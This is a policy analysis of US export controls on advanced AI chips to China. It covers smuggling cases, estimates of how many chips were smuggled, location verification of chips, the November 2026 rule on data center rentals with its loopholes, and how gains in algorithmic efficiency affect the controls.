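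The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is the weakest of the three. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that it had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not check. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and prosecutors have not charged it. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had put the company on its no-sale list after meeting obstruction when it tried to inspect some shipments.

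### How quickly the government acted

US authorities opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. It also listed six other companies in Southeast Asia, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* gives the official reason as a "significant risk" of diversion. Since the department doesn't have to prove diversion, it could have acted earlier.

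These were also the first names the department had added to the blacklist since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, which then handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Adding names to the blacklist takes little money or staff compared with inspections, so the 13-month gap looks more like a decision than the result of a shortage of resources.

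Experts disagree about the listing's effect. Chris McGuire, the former US official, argues that it has almost none because the department left out "Footnote 4", the label that extends a listing to certain foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so Megaspeed needs a licence and will probably not get one. In response to the listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve the seven companies.

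### From cases to a total

Epoch AI made two estimates of total chip smuggling. The first adds up public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China. These come to about 157,000 chips, equal in computing power to 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of these H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so almost 90 percent of the total comes from two cases that have not gone to trial.

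Epoch AI then adjusted this number down for allegations that may be wrong or exaggerated, and up for undiscovered smuggling. A rough version of the calculation shows that the upward adjustment matters more. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumed that reports are typically about 80 percent accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If investigators have found 80 percent of all smuggling, the real total is about 190,000. If they have found a quarter, it is about 600,000, and if they have found 10 percent, it is 1.5 million.

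Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for diversion, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the least supported number in the estimate. Epoch AI bases its best guess of about 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Smuggling tons of hardware may be easier or harder to detect than fraud, and the chip cases don't show which.

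The second estimate is based on resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and vendors advertise openly. Epoch AI estimated that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and multiplied the two numbers. With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, for example, the total would be 120,000. Epoch AI then raised the result because some companies probably arrange their own smuggling. The median for resale is about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one for diversion, and got 660,000.

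The resale estimate is a fairly weak check on the diversion estimate, because both rely on press investigations and may count some of the same chips. For example, the Financial Times found that vendors had sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in about three months of 2025, many of them in Super Micro servers, some of which may be the servers in the indictment.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S*, 2025). Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk,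 a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives the medians that Epoch AI reports.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | 136,000 | 216,000 | 103,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as much computing power, because many of the later chips were Nvidia's newer B200s. The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are close partly because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors from CNAS.

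Trade statistics give a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but those can't easily explain a sixfold gap. Because the estimate covers only one route, it makes a total well below 290,000 less likely but does little to narrow the upper end of the range.

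IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia officially sold almost none there. That count is harder to reconcile with these estimates. If smugglers had brought in most of those chips, they would have moved more in six months than Epoch AI's median estimate for the previous two years, which seems unlikely after the arrests of 2025 and 2026. IDC may be counting weaker chips that need no licence or stock that arrived earlier.

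### Each shipment is a risk

One exported copy of an encryption program was enough to defeat the controls because people could make more from it, but a chip smuggler has to get many shipments through. Smuggling 200,000 chips to a Chinese company in eight-chip servers, 250 servers at a time, would take 100 shipments. If each shipment has a 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it is about 0.6 percent.

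Each extra shipment of chips makes a smuggler more likely to be discovered. Discovery also exposes past shipments, because every server has an invoice, a payment, a serial number and a customs form. Prosecutors reconstructed Hsu's scheme from his bank transfers and shipping papers. With encryption programs, each extra export attempt made success more likely, and prosecutors who caught an exporter could do nothing about the copies already abroad.

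Smugglers also have to pay for every chip. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and that one broker sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million. If 200,000 H100s cost $6 billion legally, smuggled ones would cost $9 billion to $12 billion. The buyer also needs as much electricity as a lawful owner and has to repair the servers without openly asking the manufacturer for help.

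Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years is about 466,000 chips, or roughly 58,000 eight-chip servers that someone had to buy, move across borders and install. A handful of large buyers can place orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few schemes may account for much of the total. That would help smugglers, who wouldn't need thousands of couriers, but it would also let the government stop much of the flow by closing a few companies' accounts.

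### Is it still only a leak?

Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's AI computing power but a large share of China's. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, so if the aim is to keep nearly all advanced chips out of China, the controls were working fairly well. But Epoch AI says that 300,000 would be a quarter of the computing power China acquired legally or made at home, which implies that those sources supplied only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips therefore increased China's computing power by about 55 percent. The increase would be about 24 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 133 percent at the high end, in which case most of China's AI computing power had been smuggled.

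Smuggled chips also provide more computing power than some legal sources. Nvidia sold China about 220,000 H100-equivalents of its H20 chip, a third of the smuggled total, for nearly $18 billion between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and smugglers brought in a little more than half that amount in 2025. The licensed H200s could have provided far more computing power than the smuggled chips, but few have arrived.

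The share probably understates how useful the smuggled chips are for training. They include H100s and B200s, while most legal imports were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to fit the rules. Chinese developers have also had trouble training on Huawei's chips. A company that can get a few thousand B200s may use them for the work its other chips do badly.

However, the chips do not form one big cluster. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and another described one order of 2,000. Government laboratories openly buy even fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Scattered chips are fine for running models and small experiments, but not for training a leading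 model. The Super Micro servers may be the main exception, since a single customer could have taken a large number of them.

The effect can also be measured in time, which matters if the controls are meant to cause delay. At the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues found for training computation, 55 percent more computing power equals nearly four months of growth. Epoch AI's low estimate corresponds to about two months and its high estimate to about seven. Any single developer would gain less, because these figures assume that Chinese developers could pool all the smuggled chips, which they can't. The gain would also shrink unless smugglers brought in more chips every year to keep up with developers elsewhere.

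Smuggling at this scale is significant, but still very different from the spread of encryption. It has almost certainly defeated the aim of denial, since Chinese buyers have had chips that the rules barred. It has shortened the delay by some months and undermined visibility, because the government learns of these chips only when an investigation succeeds, and the best outside estimates differ by a factor of more than five.

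The amount of smuggling depends partly on what Chinese companies can get legally. The $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times found came just after Washington restricted the H20. The arrests make smuggling harder, as do the licence requirements that the government added in November 2026 for five countries, some of them common transit points. But demand for smuggled chips may stay high while Beijing limits imports of the H200.

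### Checking where a chip is

The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment show why occasional data center visits may not be enough. An inspector can see that a box has the right serial number but can't easily tell what is inside. Some members of Congress want chips to include a way to verify their location.

One method uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another machine can't answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

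A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. A disconnected chip does not reply at all. The method therefore can't find a smuggled chip in China. With it, however, officials can learn within days that 250 servers have stopped replying, when they might otherwise wait months for an inspection. It also makes a box with a copied serial number useless as a decoy.

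Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, can already do part of this, though Nvidia markets it mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health of their chips. Until late 2026 it was optional, so anyone planning to divert chips could leave it off. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had bought. Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to customers who refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. Its main sanction is to stop selling to them, which works on companies that want to keep buying chips but not on a shell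 company set up for a single purchase.

Nvidia has opposed laws that would make such checks compulsory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." But the proposed location checks wouldn't be secret, since the law would require them and customers would know about them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the main bill, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately that the mandates were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia did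 not respond when reporters asked about his account, and its own tool suggests that at least a basic version is feasible.

That bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it, as far as practicable. Commerce would choose whether the mechanism is hardware, software or a physical measure such as periodic inspection.

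Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic inspections give a smuggler time to prepare and that a wait of up to a year is too long. The Super Micro indictment supports the first objection because it describes such preparation. If Commerce accepted periodic inspections alone, the law could add little to what the department already does. The wait matters less for chips exported later, but the requirement would do nothing about chips already in China.

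The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it and several other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House speaker and the Democratic leader had both backed adding chip restrictions of some kind. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

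## Does renting computing power abroad get around chip controls?

Chinese companies have also rented time on Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Until recently, many of the companies involved treated this as legal. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for the larger arrangements. The new rule makes it harder to train a leading model on rented chips, but a Chinese company can still get smaller amounts of computing power in several ways.

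### How the gap arose

Whether a chip export needed a licence depended mainly on where the chip was going and who would receive it. Suppose that in early 2026 a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s for a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Malaysia was not yet on the list of countries to which chip exports needed a licence, and the buyer was not Chinese, so Nvidia could ship the chips without one. Engineers in Beijing could then log in and use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that such remote use was not an export.

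BIS had partly anticipated the problem in October 2023, when it required a licence for advanced chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could apparently rent them from another company in Malaysia without one.

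In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned about cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Anyone supplying such a provider with advanced chips was to treat the training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but could go ahead with the sale after resolving the red flag.

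Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said that much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google.

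Patel's figure doesn't show how many AI chips Chinese companies were renting, because data centers also hold ordinary servers. But even a tenth of three gigawatts would be enough to run 200,000 H100s. Renting also has an advantage over smuggling for training, because smuggled chips mostly reach China in batches of a few hundred, while a data center can rent out thousands that are already connected to one another. The customer also doesn't have to find a building, electricity or spare parts.

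### The new data center control

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and 19 others.

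The threshold applies to all such customers of a data center together. For example, a data center in Osaka might have 2,000 H100s and rent 500 of them to a Chinese games company and 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. Either customer alone would be well below the threshold, but 800 H100s have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so a supplier who knows about both customers needs a licence to send the data center more chips.

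The count also covers "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one Chinese customer's cluster across several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

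According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries. If a Thai start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the data center needs the same authorization as if it had rented the chips directly to the client.

No licence is needed if the data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks videos for a social media user, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, and can't generate new content. This exemption should help companies like ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations. It is also a weak point in the rule, because the same chips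 can train a language model, and a data center operator may not be able to tell what its customers are running.

### Who has to check

BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the data center's screening records, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. The ownership test is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructuring. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

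The obligations continue after the sale. If the operator in Osaka buys chips for Japanese customers and two years later rents them to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn buyers about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The licence requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them.

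Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, but it has not said what factors it will consider. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline. An operator in that position would have to either drop a major customer or risk its supply of chips.

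### Five countries and the foundries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is and whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. When it reviews applications, it will look at each country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to a separate briefing in the National Law Review (2026).

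Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if the supplier reports each month on the parties, the chips, their TPP and the quantity, but the data center control still applies to them. An American cloud company could send 10,000 H200s to its own site in Johor without a licence, but it would need one if it planned to rent 1,000 of them to Chinese companies. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve, and the data center control applies there too.

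The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. It removes some of the tests a factory could use to show that such a chip is below the control threshold. The change applies to designers that are located, or have parent companies, in China, the five newly listed countries or several others. Those designers now generally need to be approved or authorized. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia might have had a Malaysian subsidiary order its own chips from a foreign factory.

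### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Twelve million TPP is the rated performance of about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. It takes fewer chips of newer models to reach that total, according to a calculation in the National Law Review.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
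| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice that amount in a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers use about one megawatt.

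The threshold is also low for training leading models. At the 30 percent of rated speed that Sastry and colleagues assume, 758 H100s would need about 2.8 years to repeat the estimated training computation of GPT-4, a model from 2023. A model that took a tenth as much computation would need a little over three months. Computing power below the threshold is therefore still enough to train small models, run experiments, and run models that someone else has trained. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs two eight-chip servers, 700 H100s could run about 43 copies.

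Because the threshold is fixed and chips get faster, each generation will need fewer chips to reach it. Officials kept raising the supercomputer threshold in the 1990s for the same reason. Data centers will probably press BIS to raise this one too as their ordinary customers start to exceed it.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns the movement of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out a chip in Osaka isn't obviously moving any of these, so BIS attached the licence requirement to the chip. Formally, the licence covers exporting, re-exporting or transferring hardware that will have a particular use, which is similar to the older rules on goods for weapons programmes. In the rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted by The Vanguard USA.

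The best argument against BIS is that it had advised that supplying computing power was outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued the rule. The bill will lapse if it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

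BIS's authority is probably strongest when an exporter sells chips that it knows will serve Chinese customers. It is weaker when a foreign operator changes the use of chips it already owns, because BIS has to treat the change as a transfer. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the required licence would be an exception to. But BIS can use its blacklist to cut off a data center that ignores the deadline, so an operator that wants more Nvidia chips may comply without challenging it in court.

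BIS has also claimed that some of these rentals were already illegal. In its reading, the 2023 requirement covered chips exported for a data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. This test has no minimum size, so a data center that has 600 H100s and rents 400 to one Chinese company is below the new threshold but subject to the older requirement. BIS wrote that companies in violation should report themselves.

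Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and the National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along unnoticed. The 2023 wording offers BIS some support, since a data center built mainly for one Chinese tenant is arguably "for" that tenant. But BIS's reading is hard to reconcile with its May 2025 statement, which treated cloud training for Chinese companies as a red flag. If the larger rentals had already needed a licence, BIS could have said so then.

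### First reactions

Officials inside the US government also disagreed. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

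The rule also came days after Jensen Huang resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the scandal had driven the decision. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Doshi may be right about the timing, but the House had passed its bill addressing the same gap ten months earlier.

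China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The Chinese government's interest in remote access is less simple than its interest in the H200, whose import it restricted to protect domestic chipmakers. Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers computing power without bringing American hardware to the mainland.

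### What a landlord can do that a software seller could not

Renting lets people use chips without possessing them, which creates a problem similar to the one encryption software posed. In the 1990s, a user in Shanghai could get strong encryption without any shipment that customs officers could stop. A user there can now get the output of 1,000 H100s the same way.

A data center that rents out computing power bills its customers every month, so it has to know who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It can also close their accounts. Someone who put an encryption program on a website didn't know who had downloaded it or how much they used it, and couldn't take it back. Before November 2026 the US government made little use of the data centers' information, because it had not clearly required a licence for renting. With a licence requirement, the government could learn more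 about Chinese computing from rentals than from smuggled chips, or even from licensed sales to China, where it is hard to check on a chip after delivery.

However, closing an account only stops future use. If a Chinese developer rents 5,000 chips for three months to train a model, it can download the finished weights in a few hours. It then has the model permanently, just as people who downloaded the encryption program had that, although the developer still needs chips to run the model. Controls on renting therefore have to work before or during training, so it matters how long a customer can hide its identity.

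### Intermediaries

The simplest way to hide is to rent through someone else. The rule covers indirect access, but a supplier learns about a data center's customers mostly from the data center's documents, which rely on what those customers say. A customer's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, but a convincing lie does not. Prosecutors in the chip smuggling cases described shell companies and staged inspections. A shell company in Singapore that claims to be training models for itself would be cheaper to set up than a warehouse of dummy servers.

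But a false tenant has to keep up the story for as long as it uses the chips, while a smuggler is done once the chips arrive. Renting 5,000 H100s at the Amazon price that Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost about $245 million a year. A new company with a few employees and no products would have trouble explaining where that money came from if the data center asked. BIS wants data centers to look for suspicious tenants, but many may not want to, because they could lose the rent. The control works best on operators that need American chips every year and could lose more than one customer's rent.

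### Split workloads

A customer could also split its rentals among many data centers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated data centers and is the only Chinese customer at each. It would have 14,000 H100s, and no data center would be over the threshold. The older requirement wouldn't apply either, as long as the company used less than half of each site.

Splitting inference across sites has almost no drawbacks, because each site can hold its own copies of a model and answer its own users without exchanging anything with the others. Training across sites is harder, and developers have so far managed it only with fairly small models. Connecting the sites could also make them "linked data centers" that together exceed the threshold. But if the customer links the sites with its own software, the operators may not know about it, and the licence requirement depends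 on knowledge.

### Operators beyond American reach

Nvidia's chips stay under US rules wherever they are, including inside foreign-made servers, so the rules apply to nearly every data center with good AI chips. They are harder to enforce abroad, because BIS can't inspect a data center in another country without that country's permission. Its main threat is to stop future supplies. That works on an operator that wants next year's chips, but one with three-year-old H100s and a long contract with a Chinese tenant might decide that it doesn't need them.

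BIS has therefore also threatened host countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia had already started to cooperate. Days before the rule came out, its trade ministry said the country would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and its minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help show how many chips Malaysia has, but not who uses them remotely.

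Operators could also use non-American chips. Huawei is the obvious supplier, but it can't meet demand in China, and BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks violating US rules. For the next few years, a Chinese company looking for a large cluster outside the controls is unlikely to find many sellers.

The controls also leave a surprising gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, according to the National Law Review. American authorities can at least investigate a data center on their own territory. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would also make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, with separate requirements for foreign resellers and for training large AI models. The department had not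 finalized it by March 2025.

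## Do efficiency gains make the chips matter less?

A Chinese company can rent about 750 H100s from a foreign data center without reaching the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Those chips become more useful every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. But developers with 200,000 chips benefit from the same improvements, so efficiency gains weaken chip controls much more for some purposes than for others.

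### How the compute for a given result falls

Developers reduce the computation a model needs in several ways. They can change the design of the neural network, as they did in replacing the older LSTM with the transformer, which current language models use. They can train on better text, by filtering out junk or writing examples that resemble the tasks they care about. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, lets a developer buy more operations per dollar but doesn't change how many the model needs.

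The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s do about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them a little over ten and a half years, which is too long to be practical. But if the computation needed falls to a third every year, it will be 1/27 as much after three years, and the same chips can finish in about 140 days.

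### Three, six or sixty times a year

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. The paper found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, though the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

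*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year. The paper uses 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It assumes that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *k* is how much a developer gains by using more compute with the same recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. Comparisons of models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual reduction factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

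The answer is very sensitive to *k*, an estimate based on only four models in each generation. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly fall by a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20. The full range is from 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress in efficiency.

The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used so far to reach each level on an index of ten benchmarks. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models have a large influence.

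A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result, because their developers had probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 times per year and the average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Scher guessed that progress over the next year would be 20 times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

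These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catching up, or how efficiently a developer can repeat a result that another has already achieved. That developer can copy methods and train on the first model's answers. The threefold estimate is closer to how fast the basic methods improve. The catch-up rate matters more to a government that wants to withhold a known capability.

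Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that compares these studies, gives a best guess of a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It also notes that some of the statistical models falsely assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which might make one of the estimates as much as nine times too high.

The table shows what each rate would mean for the 750 H100s. It also gives the delay before a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can repeat the leader's training run in the same time. This requires a tenfold improvement in efficiency, which takes ln 10 / ln *g* years at a rate of *g* times a year.

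| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 750 H100s after three years | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 140 days | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 18 days | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 4 days | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 23 hours | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 26 minutes | 7 months |

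The fastest rate probably can't last for three years, because it would mean training a model equal to a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation one in 26 minutes on 750 chips by 2029, which is hard to believe. But the delay in the last column depends much less on the rate. Going from 3 to 60 times a year makes the training run about 8,000 times shorter after three years, but cuts the delay only from about two years to a little over half a year.

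Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new designs at several scales. A modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern continues, much of the apparent gain from better methods comes from using a few good methods at a larger scale, which takes chips. However, the largest of these experiments used only about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a hundred-millionth of the run in the example.

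### Who gains from efficiency

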